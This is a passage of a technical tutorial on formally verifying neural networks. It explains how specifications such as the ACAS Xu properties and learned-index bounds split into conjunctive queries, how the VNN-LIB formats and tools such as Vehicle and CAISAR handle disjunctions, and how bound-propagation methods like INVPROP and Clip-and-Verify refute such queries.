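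The database stores its records in key order, so a key that falls between two stored keys should map to a position near theirs. Let Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁ be neighbouring stored keys, Pᵢ and Pᵢ₊₁ their positions, and ε the permitted error. One entry of the specification is:

- for every k from Kᵢ to Kᵢ₊₁, Pᵢ − ε ≤ F(k) ≤ Pᵢ₊₁ + ε

The entries include keys that are not in the database, because a user can search for a range whose ends match no record. Running the network on every stored key would miss those keys.

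A counterexample to an entry gives a position that is too low or too high, so each entry produces two conjunctive queries. The full specification has 150,000 entries and therefore 300,000 queries.

Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint so that the two entries together limit the error at every stored key to ε. At the stored key Kᵢ₊₁, the entry to its left requires an output of at most Pᵢ₊₁ + ε, and the entry to its right requires an output of at least Pᵢ₊₁ − ε.

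He and colleagues generated specifications with between one and hundreds of thousands of entries. When they ran α,β-CROWN on files with 1 to 800 entries, the time grew linearly because the version they used checked one entry at a time. They recommended checking many entries together, which suits a graphics processor. Two years later, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of learned-index specification in *NN4SysBench*, and α,β-CROWN's average time on the smaller network still varied with specification size, from about 3 to 73 seconds. Reading a file that contains many properties also takes noticeable time. *TorchVNNLIB* converts the text files to a binary form that its documentation describes as 10 to 100 times faster to load.

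Lin and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of entries by proving that the network is monotonic, meaning that a larger key never gets a lower position, and bounding the error only at the stored keys. This would require far fewer entries. For any k between Kᵢ and Kᵢ₊₁, the two conditions give Pᵢ − ε ≤ F(Kᵢ) ≤ F(k) ≤ F(Kᵢ₊₁) ≤ Pᵢ₊₁ + ε, which is what the interval entry requires. Checking a stored key takes one evaluation of the network, so only monotonicity would need a verifier. But the monotonicity proof has to cover the whole key range and could be much harder than proving any single entry.

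### When the counts multiply

Suppose the precondition is an "or" of p boxes and the negated postcondition has q terms after simplification. If the same postcondition applies in every box, pairing each box with each term gives p × q queries. Property 6 has two boxes and four terms, so it gives 2 × 4 = 8 queries.

The number of boxes multiplies when several inputs can each lie in more than one interval. If a property allows two intervals for the angle and, independently, three for the speed, it has six boxes. With four output terms, that makes 24 queries.

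If each box has its own postcondition, the counts add instead of multiplying. Box i contributes only its own qᵢ terms, so the total is q₁ + q₂ + … + q_p. Applying the product rule to the learned index would pair 150,000 intervals with 300,000 output terms and give 45 billion queries, nearly all of them wrong. One of them would combine the smallest keys with the lower limit for the largest keys, and it would be sat for any accurate network because the smallest keys belong at low positions. A program that reads all the input intervals into one list and all the output conditions into another loses the pairing and makes this mistake.

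The product is also only an upper limit on the number of queries needed. A box that lies inside another needs no separate query if both have the same postcondition. Adding units that compute the minimum of the four rival scores in property 6 would reduce the number of queries to one per box.

### Overlaps and regions that are not boxes

If two boxes partly overlap and have the same postcondition, the overlap doesn't change the answer, although the verifier checks the shared part twice. Removing the overlap can create more work than it saves, because cutting a small box out of the middle of a larger one leaves up to 2n boxes for n inputs, or up to ten for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. If the postconditions differ, both boxes must stay whole, because an input in the overlap has to satisfy both conditions.

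To check monotonicity, Lin and colleagues compare two keys k and k′ by placing two copies of the network side by side and taking the difference of their outputs. The input region is k ≤ k′, a triangle with one sloping side. In an example about database queries that select by year, they make the region a box by requiring one year to be below 2015 and the other above it.

This box contains only pairs on opposite sides of 2015. If the dividing value is in the middle of the range, the box covers half the triangle. Dividing each half of the range the same way gives three boxes in total, which cover three quarters, and another round gives seven boxes that cover seven eighths. No finite number of such boxes covers the whole triangle. Replacing the leftover triangles with squares would cover the rest, but the squares would also include pairs in the wrong order, and for a strictly increasing network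 every such pair is a false counterexample.

Moving the sloping limit to the output side avoids both problems. The LinearizeNN benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 requires a controller's output to stay within a band around a linear function of its input. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs, followed by a linear layer. The same method turns k ≤ k′ into the output inequality k − k′ ≤ 0. The query then has an ordinary input box and one more inequality in each output term, and the number of queries stays the same.

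Copying also works for some curved regions. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the inputs lie in a ring where V, a function used to prove that a controlled drone is stable, is between two constants. If V is one of the network's outputs, the ring can be written as two more output inequalities.

Some tools accept other shapes. ModelVerification.jl's *Input-Output Specification* lists several for its CROWN solvers, including polytopes, which are regions bounded by linear inequalities. The listed shapes are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. A convex shape that contains both boxes of property 6 must therefore also contain the head-on angles between them, and the smallest such shape is the enclosing box.

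### Discrete inputs

An input that can take only a few values needs one query per value, with the input's lower and upper limits both set to that value. The ACAS Xu designers built in this split by using a separate network for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks, so it takes 45 queries.

Categorical inputs are often one-hot encoded, with m inputs for m categories, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. Splitting gives m queries, one per category, whereas m independent 0-or-1 inputs would give 2ᵐ. Letting each input range from 0 to 1 replaces these with a single query over a box. An unsat answer is still valid, but a counterexample may be half one category and half another, which never occurs in practice.

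In their networks for cardinality estimation, which predict how many rows a database query will return, He and colleagues avoid the issue by keeping the one-hot inputs fixed. Fewer than ten inputs vary, and each specification covers one kind of database query. A solver with native disjunction support can take "x = 0 or x = 1" as a constraint. Ladner and colleagues also describe SobolBox, a search tool with a special mode for networks with binary inputs and outputs. In that mode, it can find counterexamples but never returns unsat.

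### Checking that the boxes cover the region

A missing box is as dangerous as a missing output term, because every remaining query can still return unsat. The most serious gaps can come from translating a property from words into numbers. Property 6 is supposed to concern any sufficiently distant intruder, but its heading range of 0.005 radians is less than 0.1% of all headings. Katz and colleagues describe property 10 as advising clear-of-conflict "for a far away intruder", but its θ runs from 0.7 to 3.141592, which covers only intruders on the left. A trained network need not treat the two sides alike, so proving property 10 establishes nothing about intruders on the right.

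Once someone has written down the intended region precisely, a program can compare it with the boxes. For a single input, it sorts the intervals by their lower limits and checks that each one starts no later than the highest upper limit among the earlier intervals. On the learned index, this check would find no gap between stored keys, but it would find that the entries leave out keys below the smallest stored key and above the largest.

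With several inputs, adding up the boxes' volumes can show whether they cover the whole region, provided the boxes do not overlap. Lin and colleagues divide the two-dimensional input space of another benchmark into 100 × 100 equal cells and verify each one separately. The cells' areas must add up to the area of the whole space, and one missing cell leaves the total 0.01% short. If boxes overlap, the area counted twice can offset a gap of the same size, so the total looks correct. Inputs with a fixed value have zero width and must be left out when multiplying widths to get a volume.

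A general SMT solver can check whether any collection of boxes covers the intended region by searching for a point in the region that lies outside every box. A point is outside a box if at least one input is below its lower limit or above its upper limit, so the query contains many "or"s. But the query doesn't include the network, so it is usually far easier than the verification itself.

For property 6, this check finds a gap if the intended region includes every angle at least 0.7 radians from the nose. The intervals stop at ±3.141592, just short of ±π (3.14159265…), so they omit a sliver directly behind the aircraft that is about an inch wide at 62,000 feet. Extending both intervals slightly past ±π closes the gap. The boxes then include a few angles that cannot occur, but an unsat answer remains valid.

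## Specification formats and the tools that do the splitting

Software usually does the rewriting described in the last two sections. A front end can do it while compiling a readable specification, a parser while loading a query file, or the verifier internally. Each program receives only the previous one's output, so if one drops or misreads an "or", later programs cannot recover it.

### VNN-LIB 1.0

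Most verifiers read queries from text files in the VNN-LIB format and the network from a separate file in ONNX, a format for trained models. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of VNN-LIB, which borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The operator comes first, so `(<= Y_0 Y_1)` means y₀ ≤ y₁. Each `assert` adds a condition, and all the conditions must hold together.

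Demarchi and colleagues described the format in prose, without a formal grammar, and allowed two notations for the entries of a multi-dimensional array. Every verifier team wrote its own parser, which Roy and colleagues report led to mutually incompatible variants of the language.

The prose was also ambiguous about negation. Demarchi and colleagues treat the output constraints as a description of safe outputs, and suggest a disjunction when there are several safe zones. In their example, a cruise controller's acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, and the constraints state those limits. VNN-COMP instead interprets a file as a definition of counterexamples. Under that rule, the cruise-control query is whether any input leads to a permitted acceleration, so a correct controller gets the answer sat.

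### Property 8 in VNN-LIB 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and the competition adopted it in 2026. A file now has a version line, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. In the formal grammar, a condition is either a comparison or at least two conditions joined by "and" or "or", so the connectives can nest to any depth. Roy and colleagues note that version 1.0 had the same connectives. Version 2.0 also defines precisely which files are valid and what they mean.

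Without the version line and the input limits, property 8 looks like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (or
  (and (< Y[0,2] Y[0,0]) (< Y[0,2] Y[0,1]))
  (and (< Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (< Y[0,3] Y[0,1]))
  (and (< Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (< Y[0,4] Y[0,1]))))
```

The three lines inside the "or" are the terms WR, SL and SR derived earlier. The declaration assumes a model that stores its five scores as one row, so `Y[0,2]` is the score for weak right. The type `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers.

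The grammar has no "not" or "implies", so someone has to negate the requirement before writing the file. It does have `!=`, which is an implicit "or" because y₀ ≠ y₁ means y₀ < y₁ or y₀ > y₁.

The grammar would also accept property 8 before distribution, as an "and" of two "or"s with four comparisons each. This form is easier to derive, but it leaves the distribution to the verifier, which may produce all 16 terms. The two forms differ far more in size for the object-detection property with 845 boxes. Under the assumptions used earlier, its nested form needs 845 × 20 = 16,900 comparisons, which fit in a file of ordinary size, but a program that tried to convert it to DNF would never finish.

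The competition's rule is narrower than the grammar. Ladner and colleagues specify disjunctions over conjunctions for both preconditions and postconditions, which excludes the nested form. Afzal and colleagues observe that most verifiers are optimized for still simpler postconditions, with only "and" or only "or" between linear inequalities. They add that adapting a verifier requires a deep understanding of its code, and that the code of some commercial tools is not available. The assertion above satisfies both the grammar and the competition rule, but it is an "or" of "and"s, so it is more complex than the postconditions most verifiers are optimized for.

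### What the parser passes on

The verification algorithm works on the parser's output rather than the text of the file. In the format that VNN-COMP tools have traditionally used, this output is a list of input boxes, each with a list of output conjunctions. Stan Bak wrote the competition's example parser, and David Shriver's later package *vnnlib* can replace it without other changes because it produces output in the same format. PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python* documents the official package for version 2.0, which can convert conditions to DNF and then to the format of earlier competitions. A team can therefore adopt the new language without changing its verification code, but the conversion removes any nesting in the file before the verifier starts.

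The documentation of *TorchVNNLIB* gives a similar layout in detail. Each combination of a box and a conjunction becomes two arrays. One has a row for each input, with its lower and upper limits. The other has a row for each output inequality, consisting of a constant b followed by one coefficient per output, and the row means that b plus the weighted sum of the outputs is at least 0. Property 8 becomes three such pairs, all with the same five rows of input limits. The output array for WR is:

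| b | y₀ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | y₀ − y₂ ≥ 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0 |

This layout cannot record that an inequality was strict, so a `<` in the file becomes ≤, which adds the ties discussed earlier.

*TorchVNNLIB* also sorts the VNN-COMP 2024 files by structure. About 58% contain no "or", and another 24% have a single input box and an "or" over outputs. Adding three more patterns, where the "or" covers input regions, both inputs and outputs, or whole pairs of input and output conditions, brings the total to about 97%. The program handles these patterns with quick text matching and sends the rest through a full parser that flattens them to DNF. Deeply nested conditions are therefore rare in the benchmarks, though the competition's format rule would exclude them even if users wanted them.

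### Vehicle

A front end lets the user write the requirement itself and generates the query files from it. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the method used by one such front end, Vehicle. Vehicle's language has "for every", "there exists", "not", and arithmetic on quantities meaningful to the user, such as a distance in feet before it is scaled for the network.

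Vehicle compiles "for every x, P holds" by negating P and building a list of intermediate queries joined by "or". VNN-LIB files can contain only the network's input and output variables, so Vehicle must next solve for the user's variables in terms of these variables and substitute the result.

This substitution can force Vehicle to split an intermediate query that contains an "or". If one branch gives v = x and another gives v = x + 2, no single substitution works for both, so Vehicle makes a separate query for each branch. An "or" outside the quantifiers goes into a tree that records how to combine the answers.

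Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. They do not break down the total, but the counting rules from the previous sections reproduce it:

| Properties | Queries each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 9, 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |
| All ten | | 42 |

The total is 42 only if property 8 contributes all 16 terms. With the three simplified terms, it would be 29. Vehicle thus appears to distribute the condition without removing redundant terms, so a user who wants three queries should describe the unsafe outputs directly in the specification.

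Daggitt and colleagues leave the exponential growth caused by disjunctions out of their analysis of compilation time. They argue that solving the resulting queries would take far longer than generating them. Vehicle's older manual page, *Verifying a specification*, warns users which constructs increase the number of queries: "if", "and" under "for every", and "or" under "there exists". The "and" is on the list because negation turns it into an "or".

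### CAISAR

CAISAR's Marabou driver once had a step that split disjunctions. Bobot (2021) removed it in a code change titled *[Marabou] Negate the goal*, commenting that disjunction handling "is not needed".

Marabou still received only conjunctions, because the same change made the driver negate the requirement, which turns each "or" into an "and". The change therefore did not add native disjunction support. CAISAR continued to split a requirement at each "and" and prove the parts separately.

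The new negation function rejects any "and", so for property 8 the earlier splitting step must already have rewritten the requirement in CNF, with 16 clauses that each become one query.

CAISAR has since added other ways to connect to verifiers. CAISAR (2023) announced support for VNN-LIB output and for α,β-CROWN, and the change list in OCaml's *package caisar* includes a connection to Marabou 2.0 through its Python interface. The 2021 change describes the old driver and does not show what Marabou itself can accept.

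### DNNV, DNNF and Agate

DNNV was developed because verifiers use different input formats. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) point out in *DNNV* that users had to rewrite their properties and convert their networks for each verifier they wanted to try. According to DNNV's *Property Reduction*, the tool follows the negation and DNF procedure described earlier and builds a new problem for each disjunct, expressing the output constraints as a polytope. Each new problem has a much simpler property than the original, for example that a single output must always be greater than 0.

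DNNF uses the same kind of reduction, but to look for counterexamples. It translates a property into a set of robustness problems that can be given to adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that change a network's answer. These attacks are fast but cannot prove that no counterexample exists. The reduction also helps with another difficulty that Afzal and colleagues raise, which is that gradient-guided attacks cannot always work directly on a complicated postcondition.

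Agate, which Shriver entered in VNN-COMP 2026, starts from a similar transformation but joins all the subproblems in a single model. Ladner and colleagues do not give the construction, but property 8 shows how it can work. For each term, take the smaller of its two margins, and then take the largest of the three results:

- max( min(y₀ − y₂, y₁ − y₂), min(y₀ − y₃, y₁ − y₃), min(y₀ − y₄, y₁ − y₄) )

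This number is positive exactly when at least one term holds. It simplifies to min(y₀, y₁) − min(y₂, y₃, y₄), the best safe score minus the best unsafe score. The verifier then has one query with one inequality.

Agate combined an attack with a simple form of bound propagation and finished last. Its rank is little evidence for or against joining the subproblems, because the tool was an early version and a late bug made it report invalid counterexamples.

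### When a tool does not support a construct

The safest outcome is an explicit error. CAISAR's negation function stops with a message when it meets a term it cannot handle, and Vehicle rejects specifications that place "there exists" inside "for every". Type checking in VNN-LIB 2.0 catches some other mistakes, such as an index outside the declared shape, but it cannot catch a missing negation because the file is valid with or without it.

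At the time of the competition, Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities, an ordinary construct that appears six times in the assertion for property 8 above.

Ladner and colleagues report another outcome at VNN-COMP 2026, where tools fell back to the version 1.0 file whenever they met an unknown construct in the 2.0 file. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both versions, but four of the six in the extended track existed only in 2.0. A fallback is harmless if the two files define the same counterexamples. If they differ, for instance in a strict inequality, the tool's answer applies to the 1.0 file, which the user may never have looked at.

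Silent misreading is worse, and even documentation can cause it. The *TorchVNNLIB* post explains the assertion `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` as a requirement that y₀ always be at least y₁, the opposite of the competition's rule. It also converts X₀ ≥ −1 into −1 + X₀ ≥ 0, which means X₀ ≥ 1. The program stores input limits in a separate array, so this error may exist only in the post. In a parser, the same error would shrink the input range [−1, 1] to the single value 1, and an unsat answer for that value would look like a proof for the whole range.

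Users can find out some limits in advance. Verifiers that conform to version 2.0 have a `supports` command that lists their capabilities, and PyPI's *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects the output. Its search tool can, for example, find verifiers that declare support for polynomial arithmetic and convolutional layers, though they may not implement these correctly.

### Testing with known answers

The ranking test described earlier checks the logic of a translation. It does not check the file, the parser or the verifier's reading of the result. A toy network can test all of these together. Its five outputs copy its five inputs, so the tester can choose any scores by setting the lower and upper limit of each input to the same value. For the property 8 assertion, six runs are informative:

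| Scores y₀ to y₄ | Lowest | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | clear-of-conflict | unsat |
| 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | weak left | unsat |
| 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | weak right | sat |
| 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 | strong left | sat |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | strong right | sat |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, 4 | clear-of-conflict and weak right | unsat with <, sat with ≤ |

A missing negation reverses the first five answers. If the parser treats the "or" as an "and", all three sat answers become unsat. If it keeps only the first disjunct, the answers for strong left and strong right become unsat. The last row shows whether strict inequalities are preserved.

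The tester can then use the real network to check the input side. All assertions must hold at once, so the tester can add one to the property 6 file that fixes the angle θ at 0, straight ahead. No allowed input remains, because 0 lies in the gap between the two boxes, and the correct answer is unsat whatever the network does. If the tester also fixes the other inputs at values where the network advises a turn, a verifier whose parser has merged the two boxes into one will return sat.

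## How bound propagation refutes one conjunctive query

To refute a conjunctive query, a verifier has to prove that no input in the box satisfies all of the query's output inequalities. Bound propagation works on one linear function at a time, so the verifier usually applies a simpler test and looks for a single inequality that no input in the box satisfies. When a property allows several safe actions, this test can fail even if every bound is exact.

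### Carrying one inequality back to the inputs

The inequality y₂ < y₀ holds when its margin, y₀ − y₂, is positive. If the verifier proves that the margin never exceeds 0 in the box, no input there satisfies the inequality. α,β-CROWN does the same calculation with the sign reversed, looking for a positive lower bound on y₂ − y₀.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs are x₁, from −1 to 2, and x₂, from −2 to 1. Two ReLU neurons receive these values:

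- p = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7
- q = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6

With the sign reversed to match the convention here, the margin is ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), and the query is whether it can be positive. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the range of values that each neuron can receive. Over this box, p lies between −13 and 5, and q between −2 and 22.
2. Replace each ReLU with a straight line. If z is never positive, ReLU(z) is exactly 0, and if z is never negative, it is exactly z. Otherwise, for a range from l to u, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and on or above αz, for any α between 0 and 1. An upper limit on the margin needs the upper line for ReLU(p), which is added, and the lower line for ReLU(q), which is subtracted. With α = 1, these lines are 5(p + 13)/18 and q.
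3. Substitute the formulas for p and q. The margin is at most (7x₁ + 121x₂ − 78)/18.
4. Maximize this function over the box. Both coefficients are positive, so the maximum is at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where it equals 19/6, or about 3.17.

The limit is positive, so it does not refute the query. Running the network at that corner gives p = 2, q = 1 and a margin of 1, so the corner is a counterexample. The true maximum is also 1, so the straight lines overestimate it by more than 2. A cruder method would subtract the lowest possible ReLU(q) from the highest possible ReLU(p) and get 5, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons share the same inputs.

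In a deeper network, the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer until only the inputs remain. To find the ranges for step 1, it can treat each hidden neuron as an output and run the same procedure on the layers before it. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. Each neuron can have its own α, and α,β-CROWN adjusts these values by gradient ascent to tighten the limits.

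### The test for several inequalities

The verifier can propagate all the inequalities of a query backward through the network together, using one row of weights for each. For the weak-right query of ACAS Xu property 8, this gives one upper limit for y₀ − y₂ and another for y₁ − y₂. The query is unsat if either limit is at most 0, or below 0 if the query uses ≥ instead of >. This is sound because a counterexample must satisfy every inequality.

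Li and colleagues document this rule for α,β-CROWN in terms of the requirement to be proved. A requirement "F₁ > 0 or F₂ > 0 or …" is proved on a region once the lower bound of any one F is positive there. If requirements are joined by "and", the tool adds each one to its list of open problems separately and must prove them all.

The test can fail to refute a query that is unsat. It takes the maximum of each margin over the whole box and needs one of these maxima to be 0 or lower, whereas a query is unsat when the smallest margin is 0 or lower at every input, even if different margins are smallest at different inputs. For example, refuting the weak-right query through y₀ − y₂ shows that clear-of-conflict scores no higher than weak right on every input in the box. The query would also be unsat if clear-of-conflict scored no higher than weak right on some inputs and weak left scored no higher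 than weak right on the rest.

### A query the test cannot refute

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and outputs three scores, y₀ = x, y₁ = −x and y₂ = 0.5. The controller chooses the action with the lowest score, and actions 0 and 1 are safe. For every x, at least one of x and −x is 0 or lower, so the controller never chooses action 2 and the property holds.

The DNF procedure gives a single query, y₂ < y₀ and y₂ < y₁, with these margins:

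| Margin | Formula | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| y₀ − y₂ | x − 0.5 | 0.5, at x = 1 |
| y₁ − y₂ | −x − 0.5 | 0.5, at x = −1 |

Each inequality can be met alone, so the test cannot refute the query. Tighter lines would not help, because this network has no ReLUs and both bounds are already exact.

Adding the margins refutes the query, because their sum is −1 for every x and two positive numbers cannot add up to −1. Splitting the input range at 0 also refutes it. Between −1 and 0, y₀ − y₂ is at most −0.5, and between 0 and 1, y₁ − y₂ is at most −0.5, so the simple test refutes the query on both halves.

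An "or" in the safe condition therefore makes the test less precise even when DNF yields only one query. An "and" produces more queries, but each can have a single inequality, and then the only imprecision comes from loose bounds. For a controller, every additional safe action removes one query and adds an inequality to each of the others. In an extreme case, the query for an object-detection property has one inequality for each of 845 boxes. To refute that query without any splitting, the verifier would have to show that one particular box satisfies the safe condition under every perturbation.

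### Branch and bound

Branch and bound helps because different regions can fail on different inequalities. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can split an input box along its longest side, or along the side with the largest product of width and coefficient size in the final linear function. In the two-ReLU example, both sides have length 3 but the coefficients are 7/18 and 121/18, so the second rule splits x₂. A conjunctive query has one such function per inequality, and the second rule may pick a different input for each.

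Splitting on ReLUs cannot help in the three-score example, which has none. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain that once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, an inconclusive bound means that it can construct a counterexample. They assume a final layer that reduces the property to a single number. With two separate margins, an inconclusive bound does not guarantee a counterexample. In the three-score example, both limits are positive even though no counterexample exists. A verifier that splits only on ReLUs needs another way to finish such a query, such as solving the remaining linear problem.

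### Weighted sums of the margins

More generally, the verifier can multiply each margin by a weight of 0 or more, with at least one weight positive, and add the results. A counterexample makes this sum positive, so an upper limit of 0 or lower on the sum refutes the query. With weights γ and 1 − γ in the three-score example, the sum is at most |2γ − 1| − 0.5, so any γ from 0.25 to 0.75 refutes the query. The simple test corresponds to trying only γ = 0 and γ = 1.

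If the margins are linear functions of the inputs, linear programming duality guarantees suitable weights for every unsat query. With ReLUs, such weights may not exist. For example, if the scores become y₀ = 2.5·ReLU(x), y₁ = 2.5·ReLU(−x) and y₂ = 1, one of the first two is always 0, so the controller still never chooses action 2. At x = 1 the margins are 1.5 and −1, and the weighted sum is 0 or lower only if γ ≤ 0.4. At x = −1 they are −1 and 1.5, which requires γ ≥ 0.6. No γ satisfies both conditions, but splitting the input at 0 refutes the query immediately.

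Building the "or" into the network with a unit that takes a maximum, as described at the start, produces the weights automatically. *Clip-and-Verify* includes this construction. Call the two margins m₀ and m₁. The query is unsat if the smaller margin, which equals m₀ − ReLU(m₀ − m₁), is never positive. Replacing the new ReLU with its lower line, α(m₀ − m₁), gives an upper limit on the smaller margin of (1 − α)m₀ + αm₁. The slope α acts as the weight, so a verifier that already optimizes α also searches for a good weighted sum. At α = 0.5, this limit refutes the three-score example.

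The search can also split on the extra ReLU. In the three-score example, m₀ − m₁ is 2x, so fixing this neuron as active or inactive divides the inputs at x = 0.

### Using output inequalities to tighten earlier layers

The verifier searches only for counterexamples, so it can discard any input that violates one of the query's inequalities. In the three-score example, y₂ < y₀ requires x > 0.5. On the remaining range, from 0.5 to 1, y₁ − y₂ is at most −1, so the simple test refutes the query.

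This can succeed where every weighted sum fails. In the version with ReLUs, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2, so y₀ is at most 1.25x + 1.25. Therefore y₀ can exceed y₂ = 1 only if x > −0.2, and by symmetry y₁ can exceed 1 only if x < 0.2. Any counterexample must then lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but y₀ is at most 0.5 there, so none exists.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method of this kind, INVPROP. Ordinary bound propagation computes a neuron's range from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the output inequalities. To bound a hidden neuron, it starts from that neuron's value, adds each output inequality multiplied by its own number γ ≥ 0, and propagates the sum back to the inputs. Any such choice of γ values gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent searches for a tight one. Setting every γ to 0 gives ordinary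 bound propagation.

A tighter range in one layer can now improve the ranges in both earlier and later layers, so INVPROP makes repeated passes. The computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas the computation for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly. The ranges are valid only for the query whose output inequalities INVPROP used to compute them.

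*Clip-and-Verify* reuses linear functions that branch and bound has already computed. Even when a limit is too loose to refute a box, the function behind it can rule out part of the box. In the two-ReLU example, a counterexample can exist only where (7x₁ + 121x₂ − 78)/18 is positive. Since x₁ is at most 2, x₂ must be above 64/121, or about 0.53. This shrinks the range of x₂ from [−2, 1] to [0.53, 1], which removes 84% of the box before the next round.

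The method has two forms, relaxed and complete clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box as above, with a simple formula for each input. Complete clipping keeps the sloping boundary and applies it, with a multiplier, when it recomputes the ranges of selected hidden neurons. It finds the exact best multiplier for a single boundary by sorting a short list of candidates, but when there are several boundaries it adjusts one multiplier at a time and may miss the best combination.

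In the two-ReLU example, relaxed and complete clipping give different results after a split that fixes q ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping reduces the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. ReLU(p) is then always 0, but q still reaches 2 in the new box, and with α = 1 the upper bound on the margin falls only from 3.17 to 2. Complete clipping caps q at 0, so both ReLUs are 0 and the query is unsat in this branch. Relaxed clipping with α = 0 would also have been enough here. The counterexample found earlier lies in the other branch, where q is positive.

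For a conjunctive query, a counterexample must satisfy every inequality, so the verifier can use the boundaries from all of them to shrink the same box. *Clip-and-Verify* describes using boundaries jointly in a different case, where requirements are joined by "and" and a counterexample needs to violate only one of them. In that case, the verifier must use each boundary to shrink only the box of its own query, or it could discard a real counterexample.

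### Measured gains

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on the 2023 version of the YOLO object-detection benchmark, whose network has 167,000 neurons. They chose this benchmark partly because a counterexample must satisfy a conjunction of output constraints. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 instances within four seconds each without tightening any hidden layer. It proved 48 of the remaining 116 within the five-minute limit. Applying INVPROP to the last two hidden layers raised this to 54 and sped up almost all the solved instances, but 62 stayed undecided.

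On four handwritten-digit classifiers, tested on 50 images each, INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154. The average time fell on three networks, including one where it went from 5.4 to 1.0 seconds, and rose from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds on the fourth. Each robustness query compares the correct class with one rival, so the gain comes from tightening the bounds on hidden layers, not from combining several inequalities.

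The largest effect was on a different task, finding all the states from which a controlled system enters an obstacle ten steps later. The obstacle is a rectangle, so reaching it is a conjunction of four inequalities. An earlier method enclosed these states in a region about 4,000 times their true volume. INVPROP produced a region 1.46 times the true volume and took 18 seconds instead of 43. The input limits alone barely narrow down these states, so the output constraints can help far more than in a typical robustness query.

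*Clip-and-Verify* reports results on three VNN-COMP benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the input box. Its relaxed clipping figures come from the variant that splits each box before clipping the two halves.

| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | Subproblems | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
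| | Seconds | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | Subproblems | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| | Seconds | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| nn4sys (includes learned indexes) | Subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| | Seconds | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% on lsnc and 79% on ACAS Xu. But each subproblem takes longer, and on nn4sys the total time rose by 80%. Clipping proved one more property on ACAS Xu and no more on the other two benchmarks. The paper marks its baseline as coming from the VNN-COMP 2024 report, which may have used different machines, so the times are less reliable than the counts.

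Three harder control problems give better evidence about conjunctions. Their requirements apply only inside a curved region within the input box, so a counterexample must lie in that region and break the requirement. Li and colleagues write the safe condition as a disjunction, "outside the region, or safe". Without clipping, α,β-CROWN solved none of the three problems within three days. For one model of a quadrotor drone, relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

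Clipping also helps when the verifier splits on ReLUs. In that case, the boundaries come from the splits instead of the output inequalities. On four image benchmarks, clipping raised the number of properties proved from 334 to 351.

### What α,β-CROWN applies to a conjunction

As documented, α,β-CROWN handles a conjunctive query with the any-one-inequality test and branch and bound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team lists Clip-and-Verify as new that year, for splitting on both inputs and neurons.

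auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, also supports INVPROP, according to its documentation, but the user has to switch it on and choose the layers. The team's descriptions of its competition entries, in 2025 and in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, do not mention INVPROP. A run with ordinary settings therefore may not use it to tighten the hidden layers.

The documented test compares the limits one by one and does not form a weighted sum. A user who wants a weighted sum can add the maximum unit to the model, since Li and colleagues list max and min among the operations the tool supports.

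## Running many queries: shared work, time limits and the combined verdict

Splitting a property into k conjunctive queries rarely requires k times as much computation. The queries all concern the same network and often the same input box, and much of a verifier's work depends only on the network and the box. The saving depends on how many queries the first round of bounds refutes, and on whether the queries run together or as separate jobs.

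### A formula for the total cost

Bound propagation needs a range of values for every hidden neuron. In the basic method these ranges depend on the input box but not on the output inequalities, so every disjunct tested on that box can use them. For p boxes with q disjuncts each, the cost is roughly:

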